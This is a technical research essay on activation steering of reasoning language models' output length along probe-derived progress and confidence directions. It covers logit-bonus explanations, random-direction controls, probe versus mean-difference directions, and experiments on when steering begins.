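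$$\frac{P'(u)}{P'(v)} = \frac{P(u)}{P(v)}\, e^{\alpha(s_u - s_v)}$$

If steering raises the end-of-thinking marker's score by 2 points relative to "Wait", the marker's probability relative to that of "Wait" is multiplied by about 7.4 at every position. Giving each token its own fixed score adjustment could produce the same outputs without changing any hidden states.

There is one complication. These models normalise the final hidden state before multiplying it by $W$, by dividing it by its root-mean-square size $r(h)$ and multiplying each entry by a learned weight $g$. Eisenstadt and colleagues say that they add the vector after all the attention layers, but not whether this is before or after the normalisation. If it is after, the equation above is exact. If it is before, with $N(h)$ as the normalised state, the scores become

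$$W N(h + \alpha\theta) = \frac{r(h)}{r(h+\alpha\theta)}\, W N(h) + \frac{\alpha}{r(h+\alpha\theta)}\, W(g \odot \theta)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The pattern of bonuses is still fixed, but its size now varies a little from token to token. The model's own scores also shrink by a common factor when the push makes the state larger, which has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature.

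In both cases, a strong enough push outweighs the model's usual next-token scores, and the same few tokens score highest at every step. This may have happened to Llama-8B at $\alpha = 100$, although neither study shows what the model's unfinished responses looked like.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, studied a last-layer vector of another kind. For each layer, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate vector that most improved a model's mathematics when added to its states. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector alone closed more than half of the gap between the base model and a fully trained one. They multiplied this vector by the output matrix to see which tokens it made more likely, and the top one was "To", as in "To solve this". Most of the vector's effect fell on the first token of the answer. When they removed the vector and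 put "To" at the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

Eisenstadt and colleagues don't report which tokens $W\theta$ favours, though one matrix multiplication would show this. Their printed examples closely resemble what Sinii and colleagues found. In three of the four pairs, the unsteered trace opens with "Okay, so" and goes on to "Hmm" or "Wait", while the steered one starts directly with the solution, twice with the word "To". A model that opens like a textbook will probably continue like one, so part of the saving may depend on the first word.

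### Shorter traces with the internal estimate untouched

Eisenstadt and colleagues take the shortening as evidence that the progress vector is an active control signal in the model's computation. This is hard to accept because of where they add the vector. The added vector never affects the key-value cache, so for any given text, any estimate of progress that a lower layer computed would be the same with and without steering. Steering could change this estimate only by changing the text, which any other method of changing the text could also do.

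Adding a fixed bonus to the score of the end-of-thinking marker is enough to shorten a model's traces, even if the model has no estimate of its progress. For example, a model that stops thinking with a probability of 5% at the end of each paragraph, however far along it is, produces traces that average 20 paragraphs. Adding 1 to the marker's score raises the odds of stopping from 0.053 to 0.143, which is a probability of 12.5%, and cuts the average by 60%, to 8 paragraphs.

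A last-layer probe may well get some of its accuracy from the end-of-thinking marker's score. If this one does, then $\theta$ points partly along the marker's row of $W$, and adding $\theta$ raises that score directly.

Penalising words of hesitation can also produce the same result, and two studies have tried it without a probe. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave tokens such as "wait", "alternatively" and "but" a large negative score, so that models almost never wrote them. On the AIME 2025 competition, QwQ-32B's average output fell by 31%, from 15,240 to 10,548 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so the result isn't just due to shorter outputs fitting within a tight limit.

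*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) applied a similar penalty to a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of the models that Eisenstadt and colleagues steered. The penalty shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. The same paper found that inserting one "wait" made further ones about a hundred times more likely, so preventing the first may prevent a whole series. This may explain why small nudges to single words have such large effects.

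Wang and colleagues also found that three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by distillation from larger ones, lost more than 12 percentage points on AIME 2025 under the penalty. They still did about as well as the larger model on an easier competition. Both models that Eisenstadt and colleagues steered are distilled too, and Qwen-32B showed the same pattern on easier problems, with the extra wrong answers appearing on MATH-500 but not on GSM8K at the highest limits.

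*Adaptive Overclocking* proposes varying the steering strength to limit the damage. A small language model first rates the problem as easy, medium or hard, which sets a starting $\alpha$ of 50, 30 or 10. At each token, the method then raises $\alpha$ by up to 40, with larger increases when the model is more confident about the next token. With Qwen-32B at 1,024 tokens on MATH-500, this gave 102 correct answers, compared with 95 for a fixed $\alpha$ of 100 and 75 for no steering.

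The fixed-bonus view puts this schedule in a different light. If the vector goes in after the normalisation, a small increase in $\alpha$ changes the probability of token $v$ at the rate

$$\frac{dP(v)}{d\alpha} = P(v)\left(s_v - \sum_u P(u)\,s_u\right)$$

which is close to zero for every token when one of them has nearly all the probability. So the schedule pushes hardest where pushing does least. Its benefit probably comes from easing off at the uncertain tokens, where a fixed bonus can change what the model writes.

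### Pushing a lower layer both ways

Merzouk and colleagues steered the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Their probe takes every layer's state as input, so its weight vector has one slice per layer. They took the slice $w$ for layer 8, 16 or 24, scaled it to length 1, and added $\alpha$ times the result to that layer's state at every position. They kept the prompts and the random seed the same for every $\alpha$, so each steered answer has an unsteered counterpart.

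The probe in this study predicts remaining length rather than relative position, so a positive $\alpha$ should lengthen the output, the opposite of its effect in the other study.

The table gives the ratio of each steered answer's length to that of its unsteered partner, averaged as a geometric mean so that a doubling and a halving cancel out. The brackets show the share of answers that reached the 1,024-token cutoff.

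| α | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.17 (0%) | 0.41 (25.3%) | 0.39 (0%) |
| −8 | 0.09 (0%) | 0.23 (0.2%) | 0.65 (0%) |
| −4 | 0.60 (0.6%) | 0.71 (0%) | 0.94 (0.2%) |
| 0 | 1.00 (0.5%) | 1.00 (0.5%) | 1.00 (0.5%) |
| +4 | 0.83 (0.8%) | 3.25 (67.1%) | 1.05 (0.7%) |
| +8 | 2.98 (82.5%) | 4.77 (99.9%) | 1.21 (2.1%) |
| +12 | 4.71 (100%) | 4.78 (100%) | 2.99 (58.0%) |

At layer 24, answer length increases smoothly with $\alpha$ from −8 to +8. The ratio of steered to unsteered length rises from 0.65 to 1.21, and the mean length from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 unsteered. Steering at −8 shortens answers by about a third, while +8 lengthens them by only about a fifth. At +12, steering no longer controls length, and more than half of the answers reach the cutoff.

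Steering at the lower layers gives much less orderly results. At layer 8, a push of +4 shortens the answers when it should lengthen them, and −8 cuts them to an average of 22 tokens, which is hardly enough for a worked solution. At layer 16, two thirds of the answers already reach the cutoff at +4, and −12 gives longer answers than −8. Merzouk and colleagues say they chose layer 24 and the range of ±8 after looking at all of these results. The smooth curve therefore comes from the best of three layers, in one model and on one dataset.

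There are at least two possible reasons for the difference between layers. Hidden states usually grow as each layer adds to the residual stream, so a push of fixed size is larger relative to the states at lower layers. Also, because Merzouk and colleagues fitted the slices jointly, the weights at layer 8 may partly correct for what other layers contribute. Such a slice can help the combined probe without pointing towards "more remaining" at its own layer. Fitting a separate probe for each layer, and scaling $\alpha$ to the typical size of that layer's states, would deal with both problems.

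Merzouk and colleagues didn't check whether the steered answers were correct, although GSM8K comes with an answer key. They measured quality by the average negative log-probability that the unsteered model assigns to each token of the steered text. Within the chosen range at layer 24, this was at most 0.31, compared with 0.18 for normal answers, so the steered text was still fairly probable under the original model.

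This measure misses a lot. At layer 8 with $\alpha = +12$, every answer ran to the cutoff, yet the value was only 0.24, presumably because repetitive text is easy to predict. A fluent calculation with a missing step could also score well. Sun and colleagues checked accuracy on the same problems when they steered towards the end of the reasoning, and a mild push barely changed it. But they used a different vector and scale, so we can't infer from their result what happens when a third of the answer disappears.

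Steering at the last layer adds a fixed bonus, but after steering at layer 24, eight more layers process the altered state. The push also alters the cache, so it could in principle change an internal estimate that the model uses at later tokens. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), which studies vectors that make a reasoning model backtrack, has evidence that depth matters in this way. Vectors from later layers could be explained as boosts to particular words, and they steered less well. The vector from layer 10 of the base model didn't correspond to backtracking words, yet it still made the reasoning model backtrack.

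Part of the effect of the vector added at layer 24 will still be a fixed bonus to some tokens' logits, because the residual stream carries the vector directly to the output. Measurements by Sinii and colleagues suggest that this part may not be small. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they compared the average change in the final hidden state produced by steering at each layer. For every layer but the last, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, so most of the vectors ended up favouring much the same tokens. They trained their vectors to improve accuracy rather than to change length, so the result may not apply to steering for length. Merzouk and colleagues could test this by measuring how much steering changes the final state and how constant that change is from token to token. If it is nearly constant, adding the matching bonuses at the output should reproduce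 most of the effect on length.

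## Whether the steered direction is specific to progress

Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude from a change in length that the model uses its own progress signal. The change shows this only if a random push of the same size changes length much less, and if a push that shortens text for some other reason, such as a preference for brevity, does not produce the same results. Removing the natural signal along the direction without adding anything should also make the model start to misjudge when to stop.

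The results so far compare steering along a progress direction with no steering, with prompts that ask for brevity, and with steering at other strengths and layers. These comparisons show that steering works, but they don't show why it works.

### What graded effects can establish

Two results favour the causal reading. The effect that Merzouk and colleagues found at layer 24 was graded and reversible, and in both steering studies the sign of the effect usually matched the probe's label.

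General damage to the model would probably look different. A damaged model might repeat itself or break off early, but it would tend to do the same thing whether the vector was added or subtracted. If $L(\alpha)$ is the average logarithm of the ratio of steered to unsteered length, the effect splits into a part that reverses with the sign and a part that doesn't:

$$L_{\text{rev}} = \frac{L(\alpha) - L(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad L_{\text{same}} = \frac{L(\alpha) + L(-\alpha)}{2}$$

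At layer 24 and a strength of 8, the reversing part is 0.31 and the other part is −0.12, so most of the effect reverses when the sign of the steering does. At layer 8 and a strength of 4, the two parts are 0.16 and −0.35, which looks more like damage.

However, almost any direction has a graded and reversible effect if the push is small enough. To a first approximation,

$$L(\alpha) \approx \alpha \, (g \cdot v)$$

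where $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $g$ is the gradient, which points the way that increases length fastest. Reversing $v$ reverses the effect, whatever $v$ represents. A progress direction should stand out by the size of its effect and by having the right sign, which a random direction would have half the time.

A steered direction that is specific to progress must have a larger effect than random directions, but the same approximation shows that this is a weak test. In a space of $d$ dimensions, $g \cdot v$ for a random $v$ is typically about $\lVert g \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so a random push should have about 1/64 of the largest possible effect. A direction with ten times the effect of a typical random one would still have a cosine similarity of only 10/64, or about 0.16, with $g$.

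### Random directions are not neutral

Steering in a random direction can also change what a model writes, so it is worth comparing the real direction with random ones. *Steering the Language Axis*, a study of the direction that determines which language a model writes in, describes a standard control, which is to draw random unit vectors and scale each one until the push is as large as the real one. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a probe's direction to steer stories by the open model OLMo towards or away from a category labelled "social". At the two highest strengths, a random direction lowered the rate of that category by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points.

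Compared with the random direction, the probe's direction still raised the rate by 24 and 34 points when added at the two strengths, and lowered it by 18 and 25 points when subtracted. But at the weaker strength, about a quarter of the apparent drop from subtracting it also occurred with the random direction. The paper describes a single random direction as a limited control. Even with 19 random directions, a progress direction that did no better than chance would rank first one time in 20.

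Equal size may not be a fair match either, because a push of a given size disrupts a model more in some directions than in others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) instead matches directions by their side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences. In one experiment, they steered three models towards saying "I don't know". On questions where a model's wrong answers varied from sample to sample, the steering raised abstention by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

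With stronger steering, the random direction also changed uncertain answers far more than confident ones. A model often reaches points where stopping and continuing are both likely. Steering in a random direction could change many of those choices, and therefore the output's length, without having anything to do with progress.

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measures reasoning length directly. It steers the model during the thinking stage along the direction of a probe for problem difficulty, a random direction, and a direction perpendicular to the probe's. Average reasoning length stayed between 38,000 and 41,000 tokens for all three directions at nine strengths from −3 to 3.

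Difficulty should affect how long a model reasons, so the paper treats the lack of change in length as evidence that the model doesn't use the direction its probe found. But length would also stay the same if the added vector were too small. Adding a vector of the same size that is already known to change length would show whether the experiment could have detected an effect.

### Length control without a progress label

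Several groups have controlled reasoning length with vectors that they built without any position labels. The simplest example is from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. They took one question with a long and a short piece of reasoning, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. Adding multiples of this difference to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K made its reasoning longer or shorter, depending on the sign, and they report that accuracy held up. (The paper's main method, Steering Target Atoms, first breaks the vector into smaller features with a separately trained network. No such network was available for this model, so they used the plain difference.)

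*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) gets similar control from a contrast between fast and slow thinking, and *ThinkEdit* (2025) derives a reasoning-length direction from 1,000 GSM8K problems. A direction for the model's confidence in its answer also changes length, as does the vector towards the final answer that Sun and colleagues used. At strengths up to 0.5, fewer than 1% of their outputs fell into repetitive loops, so repetition alone doesn't explain the changes in length.

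Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, also traced how such a vector takes effect. They gave two reasoning models 200 GSM8K problems, once asking for detailed reasoning and once for concise reasoning, and averaged the difference between the two prompts' hidden states at the last token. They interpreted this average by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, as if it were a final hidden state. In the middle layers, this gave words such as "detailed" and "extensive" in one direction and "concise" and "shorter" in the other.

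Du and colleagues then steered layers 8 to 15 of the 28 layers in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and layers 11 to 22 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Steering towards detail made words like "but" and "however" more likely relative to "so" and "therefore" in the layers above, and made "Wait" and similar words more likely in the last layers. It also made responses longer, while steering the other way made them shorter. Steering other groups of layers worked less well, and very strong steering made the language break down. They report no random-direction control, so it isn't clear how much of the effect depends on the vector rather than on the layers.

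At the last token of the prompt, the model has written nothing, so its relative position is zero under both requests. The vector therefore can't represent relative position, although it could represent how much text the model is likely to write. Evidently, reasoning length can change even when no one steers an estimate of the fraction completed.

A progress direction could owe its effect to an overlap with a vector like this one. If $u$ is the brevity vector, scaled to length 1, the overlap can be removed from a progress direction $v$:

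$$v_{\perp} = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

If $v_{\perp}$ still changed length as much after being rescaled to its original size, the shared part couldn't explain the effect. If the effect disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because a request for brevity might work by lowering the model's estimate of how much it has left to write.

The steered text may be a better way than the cosine to tell progress from brevity. A push towards "nearly finished" should make the model write what usually comes near the end, such as a conclusion, even when it has barely started on the problem, whereas a push towards brevity should make its working terse from the first line. The steered examples from Eisenstadt and colleagues open directly, which looks more like brevity.

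### The best probe and the best push

There is also a geometric reason to doubt that a probe's weights are the right direction to steer along. Suppose that hidden states have only two entries, and that a probe has to separate two classes of text. Between the classes, the average of the first entry differs by 4, but within each class its variance is 16. The average of the second entry differs by only 1, with a variance of 0.25. The difference between the class means is

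$$\Delta\mu = (4,\ 1)$$

The most accurate linear probe gives less weight to an entry that varies a lot within a class. When the entries vary independently, as here, it divides each difference by the variance:

$$w = \left(\tfrac{4}{16},\ \tfrac{1}{0.25}\right) = (0.25,\ 4)$$

The two classes differ mostly in the first entry, but the probe relies almost entirely on the second. The cosine similarity between the probe direction and the difference in class means, $\Delta\mu$, is only 0.30. In general, the probe direction is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance matrix. This direction best separates the classes, while $\Delta\mu$ is the average change in the hidden state from one class to the other.

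Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction adjusted for covariance, and a large one approaches the mean difference. The experiments tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. At the main layer, probing was most accurate near $\lambda = \tau$, the average within-class variance of an entry. There the probe ranked an example with the concept above one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. Steering was strongest with $\lambda$ between 10 and 316 times $\tau$.

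Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best range for steering lay closer to the mean difference than the best range for probing. This count allowed the two ranges to overlap, but in 55 of the 59 cases they were separate.

Using the probe direction weakened the steering by varying amounts. For truthfulness at the main layer, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment it had 76% to 100%, but only 22% to 54% when the probe and the steering used the same texts. The cosine similarity explains much of this. At the probe end it was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as one along the mean difference.

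Progress probes predict a number instead of a class, but the geometry carries over. Let $y$ be the label, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and $c$ the covariance of each entry with $y$. A least-squares probe with a constant term has weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}c$$

and $c$ takes the place of the mean difference, because it gives the direction in which the hidden state moves, on average, as $y$ rises. Both steering studies used probe weights. (The formula is only approximate for them, since neither steered along the full weights of a probe with a constant term.) Steering along $c$ would be a cheap addition, since it needs only saved hidden states and their labels.

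Given this finding, an erratic result like the one at layer 8 doesn't show that the layer has no usable progress signal, because the probe's weights may be a poor direction for changing it. High probe accuracy also doesn't make it more likely that a change in length came from the signal the probe reads. But the finding comes from experiments on truthfulness and sentiment, which are yes-or-no concepts, and those experiments measured changes in the probabilities of words and short answers. Nobody knows yet whether progress follows the same pattern over hundreds of tokens.

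### A readable direction that does not steer

Probes can sometimes read a property from a model's hidden states even when steering has no effect on it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step of a correct solution by Gemma-2-9B, cut off the rest and let the model continue. The model sometimes ignored the error, sometimes corrected it and sometimes followed it to a wrong answer. Linear probes on the hidden states near the error could partly predict which of these would happen.

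They took the direction of a layer 21 probe for whether the model follows the error, and added it at strengths from −10 to 10 while the model continued. In the 66 cases where the model had ignored the error, it never got the answer wrong at any strength. In the 66 cases where it had followed the error, the share of wrong answers stayed between 88% and 97%. At the highest strength this share was 90.9%, compared with 89.4% for random directions, so the probe's direction had no detectable effect of its own.

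Using eight directions from a probe worked somewhat better than using one. At the strongest setting, the model's behaviour changed in 14 of the 57 cases where it had followed the error, whereas no single direction changed it in more than 5%. If a model similarly spreads its progress estimate over several directions, pushing or deleting only one of them could miss it.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a similar result in a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. A probe predicted from the first 48 tokens of reasoning whether the answer would be correct, but steering along probe-derived directions did not improve the answers. Progress directions do fairly well compared with these two cases, since steering along them at least changes the quantity the probe predicts.

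### Deleting the natural signal

No study seems to have deleted the natural signal along a relative-position or remaining-length direction. The closest result is the head ablation by Rufail and colleagues.

The usual way to delete a single direction is the one in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026). It sets the hidden state's coordinate along a unit vector $d$ to its average value and leaves everything at right angles to $d$ alone:

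$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state. For a progress direction, this could fail to remove the information. In the two-entry example, deleting the probe's direction still leaves a difference of 3.9 between the class means, out of an original 4.1, and a new probe could use it. A slightly different edit avoids the problem by measuring the signal with $w$ but subtracting along $c$:

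$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot c}\,c$$

The covariance between $h'$ and the label is then $c - c = 0$, so no linear probe at that layer can do better than a constant guess on the data used to compute the edit. Later layers could still rebuild the estimate from earlier tokens, so the edit would have to cover every token and probably several layers. Training a new probe on the edited states would show whether any of the signal remained.

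Deleting a direction also needs a more careful control than steering does. Hidden states may vary very little along a random direction, and deleting it would then change almost nothing. The states should vary as much along the comparison directions as along the progress direction, so that each edit removes a similar amount.

Outputs could get shorter or longer after the edit just because the edit damaged the model. Prompts that ask for a set number of words, like those Zhang and colleagues used, would allow a more specific prediction. If the model relies on the signal to decide when to stop, its answers should miss the requested length by more after the edit, while the individual sentences stay about as good as before.

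### Swapping the signal between outputs

Activation patching replaces part of a model's state in one run with the corresponding part from another. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) applies this to a single direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h'_{\text{base}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v$$

In that study, the base prompt might be about someone born in the 1920s and the source prompt about someone born in the 1980s. If Llama-2-7B uses $v$ to represent birth year, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s after the swap.

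For progress, the two runs could be answers that have both reached token 600, one with 200 tokens left and the other with 1,800. Copying the second answer's coordinate into the first should make the first answer's continuations longer, and token count couldn't explain the change because it is the same in both. Copying the coordinate from a third answer that also has 200 tokens left should make little difference. The answers should also match in their current word, since swapping in the state of a token like "Wait" could lengthen the text for the reasons discussed earlier.

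A swap also keeps the coordinate within its natural range, whereas steering often pushes it outside that range. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how far steering vectors for two language tasks moved the hidden state. In Qwen, the vector that made the model put verbs into the past tense was 77 times as long as the typical natural change. In Llama, the vector for translating English into Spanish was 26 times as long. When they shrank the vectors to natural size, most of the effect disappeared.

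Replacing the whole hidden state at one layer with the state from a prompt that produced the right behaviour achieved less than 2% of the gain from replacing it at that layer and all later ones. So even if swapping a progress coordinate at one layer had no effect, the model might still use that coordinate.

Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that the model clearly uses. They trained a model to apply a series of moves to a simple state and write down the state after each move. They then changed the model's internal value for a written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had supplied a state and not just an answer.

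Remaining length also has a known rule, since it should fall by one with each token. An experimenter could keep the text fixed, lower the coordinate at one token by the equivalent of 300 tokens, and read the estimate at later tokens. If the model carries the estimate forward, the later values should also be about 300 lower and keep falling at the normal rate. If the estimate is back to its original value at the next token, the model works out any estimate afresh from the text, and testing its effect on length would require changing the coordinate at every token.

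## How the effect depends on when steering begins

No study seems to have varied when steering along a progress direction begins. Eisenstadt et al. and Merzouk et al. steered throughout the output, so their results don't show what the same steering would do if it began halfway. The evidence on timing is therefore indirect, and comes from steering along other directions, mainly one for the model's confidence in its answer, and from inserting text at different points in the reasoning.

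### Answers that the model keeps repeating

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) steered three reasoning models from the first token and, in separate runs, from token 5,000. The models were Olmo 3 32B, Qwen 3 32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ("Distill" below). Distill is the larger of the two models that Eisenstadt and colleagues steered. The questions came from three mathematics sets (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA-500) and two multiple-choice tests (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

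The researchers first looked for answer proposals, sentences in which the model gives an answer and could plausibly stop. Another language model labelled these sentences, and about 89% of its labels matched the researchers' own. In 84% to 89% of the traces, depending on the model, every proposal gave the same answer. The model still proposed that answer 4.7 to 8.6 times on average. After a proposal that wasn't the last, the next word was "Wait", "But" or another backtracking word more than half of the time. These figures exclude traces that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, in which the model may well have changed its answer more often.

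To find a direction for confidence, the researchers interrupted the trace after a proposal and added the start of a sentence in which the model rates its confidence from 0 to 9. They averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each. Then they took 100 proposals with a rating above the median ($M^+$) and 100 below it ($M^-$), and subtracted the mean hidden states at the end of the added sentence:

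$$v = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{p \in M^+} h(p) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{q \in M^-} h(q)$$

This is a difference of class means, the kind of direction that steered better than probe weights in Sadeghi and Becker's tests. The researchers measured steering strength relative to the average length of the hidden states at that layer, so a strength of 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as a typical hidden state.

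Confident proposals tend to come late in a trace, so this direction could actually represent progress through the trace. On a scale from 0 for a trace's first proposal to 1 for its last, the high-confidence group was 0.27 further along on average. Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the direction from groups matched by position, which reduced the gap to 0.05. The new direction kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking words. Position therefore explains little of that effect, so the timing results might not carry over to a direction that does represent position.

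### Starting at an answer

The smallest intervention steered only the last token of a proposal. At a strength of 1, this lowered the probability that the next word was a backtracking word by 0.22 to 0.34, depending on the model. At a strength of −1, it raised the probability by 0.36 to 0.42. Among proposals that the model had originally followed with a backtracking word, 4% to 11% of traces finished reasoning within 128 tokens without steering. Steering that one token raised the share by 10 to 26 percentage points.

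The researchers then steered every token after a proposal and compared the result with unsteered continuations from the same point. At the best steering strength for each model, starting at a mid-trace proposal shortened the continuation by 1,323 tokens on average and reduced the number of later proposals by about four. Steering in the opposite direction added 2,511 tokens and almost five proposals. Accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. The researchers appear to have chosen the strengths using these same results, which would somewhat inflate the figures.

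A comparison at a fixed strength of 0.1 avoids this problem and also gives initial evidence of how the effect depends on when steering begins. Starting at a mid-trace proposal saved 647 tokens for Olmo, 284 for Qwen and 751 for Distill. Starting at the final proposal saved 43, 2 and 105, because the trace is about to end at that point and there is little left to cut. Accuracy over both kinds of proposal stayed within 0.2 points of the unsteered level.

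More confidence makes the model more likely to keep its current answer, right or wrong, so small net changes in accuracy can hide changes in both directions. Cheng and colleagues selected wrong proposals to questions that the model had answered correctly at some other point. Without steering, 16% to 17% of the continuations from these proposals ended with the right answer. With steering, the share fell to 11% for Olmo, 15% for Qwen and 14% for Distill. They also selected correct proposals to questions that the model had got wrong in another trace. Steering reduced the share of continuations from these proposals that ended wrong from 7% to 4% for Olmo and from 9% to 6% for Distill, with no improvement for Qwen.

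### Starting at the first token or after 5,000

In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will be. Cheng and colleagues therefore also steered with a strength of 0.1 from the first token, and then repeated the experiment with a delay of 5,000 tokens. These are the average changes over the five datasets, with accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | Length, from the start | Accuracy | Length, after 5,000 tokens | Accuracy |
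|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −15.2% | −2.3 | −7.1% | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −8.4% | −0.4 | −3.0% | +0.4 |
| Distill | −20.0% | −1.2 | −10.4% | −0.7 |

On AIME, Olmo's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8% when steering began at the start, but only to 79.2% when it was delayed. The researchers argue that a model's first steps shape the rest of its reasoning, so extra confidence at that stage stops it from reconsidering important choices. The delay recovers most of the lost accuracy but gives up about half of the saving.

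The AIME result is weaker than it looks. Its percentages correspond to 97, 91 and 95 correct traces out of 120, and the 95% interval for the drop from 97 to 91 includes zero (−13.3 to +2.5 points). Distill's AIME accuracy was lower with the delay (58.3%) than with steering from the start (60.8%) or without steering (63.3%). There is stronger evidence that steering from the start lowers accuracy in Olmo's average over all five datasets, where the interval is −4.3 to −0.5 points, and in Distill's results on OMEGA-500, where it is −7.8 to −2.1. With the delay, Distill's interval on OMEGA-500 includes zero.

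### What a constant effect would look like

A smaller saving after a delay doesn't show that early tokens are more sensitive to steering. Suppose that steering always cuts whatever remains of a trace by 20%, no matter when it begins. For a trace with a natural length of $N$ tokens and an onset at token $d$, the saving is

$$S = 0.2 \times \max(N - d,\ 0)$$

Steering shortens an 8,000-token trace by 1,600 tokens if it begins at the start, but by only 600 if it begins after 5,000 tokens. It shortens a 4,000-token trace by 800 tokens from the start, but the delay eliminates this saving because the trace ends before steering begins. Across both traces, the delay reduces the total saving to a quarter, even though steering is equally effective at every point.

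The earlier example of a model with a fixed chance of stopping after each paragraph behaves this way, because a bonus for the end-of-thinking marker cuts its expected remaining length by the same fraction whichever paragraph the bonus starts at. We would therefore expect a constant effect from a direction that only makes stopping more likely.

This null model makes a prediction that the published averages can test. If steering cuts the same fraction from every trace, the share of the saving that survives a delay is

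$$K = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(N-d,\,0)]}{\mathbb{E}[N]} \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{d}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

The inequality holds because traces shorter than $d$ can't contribute a negative saving. The two traces above average 6,000 tokens, so the minimum share is 17%, and the actual share is 25%. The table gives the share of the saving that remained with the delay in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, with the null model's minimum in brackets. It leaves out GSM8K, where most traces end before the delayed steering would begin.

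| Model | AIME 2026 | OMEGA-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 64% (68%) | 76% (69%) | 77% (61%) | 44% (18%) |
| Qwen 3 32B | 116% (66%) | 119% (66%) | 14% (36%) | 22% (0%) |
| Distill | 56% (59%) | 79% (61%) | 47% (26%) | 51% (0%) |

Nine of the twelve shares are at or above the minimum, and two others miss it by only three or four points. The last, Qwen on GPQA Diamond, misses by 22 points, but Qwen's savings there were small and noisy. Qwen also saved slightly more with the delay on AIME and OMEGA-500, which is inconsistent with the null model, but the intervals for the two onsets overlap widely. Overall, the lengths give no good reason to reject a constant effect.

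They don't establish one either. Steering might work mainly at answer proposals, where the model could plausibly stop. If so, the delay would not weaken the effect in a trace whose first proposal comes after token 5,000, which could explain Qwen's results on the two hard mathematics sets. Grouping the traces by the position of their first proposal would distinguish the two explanations.

### Onset, dose and relative position

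If steering continues to the end of the trace, starting later also means steering fewer tokens. Olmo may therefore recover accuracy because the delay protects its early reasoning, or only because it is steered less. Olmo lost 0.15 points of accuracy for each 1% of length saved when steering began at the start, and 0.10 when it was delayed. For Distill, the figures were 0.06 and 0.07. Weaker steering from the first token might work as well as delayed steering, and a fair test would compare two schedules that save the same number of tokens.

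A delay also changes which traces receive any steering, since only long ones reach the onset, and these tend to come from hard problems. One design would fix both problems. The experimenter cuts unsteered traces at several points and samples steered and unsteered continuations from each cut. The steering lasts for a fixed number of tokens $w$:

$$\alpha_t = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } d \le t < d + w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

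If the proportional change in remaining length varies with $d$ while $w$ stays the same, timing has an effect independent of the dose. Varying $w$ at a fixed $d$ measures the effect of the dose.

The cuts could be at fixed token counts or at fixed fractions of the trace, and these are very different experiments. Token 5,000 is about a third of the way through Olmo's average AIME trace and four fifths of the way through its average MMLU-Pro trace. The experiments by Eisenstadt and colleagues stopped every response at 2,048 tokens or earlier, so no response would reach token 5,000. If steering begins at a fixed fraction of the trace, the null model predicts the same percentage saving at every trace length. For example, starting a quarter of the way through would save 1,200 tokens of an 8,000-token trace and 600 of a 4,000-token one, which is 15% of each.

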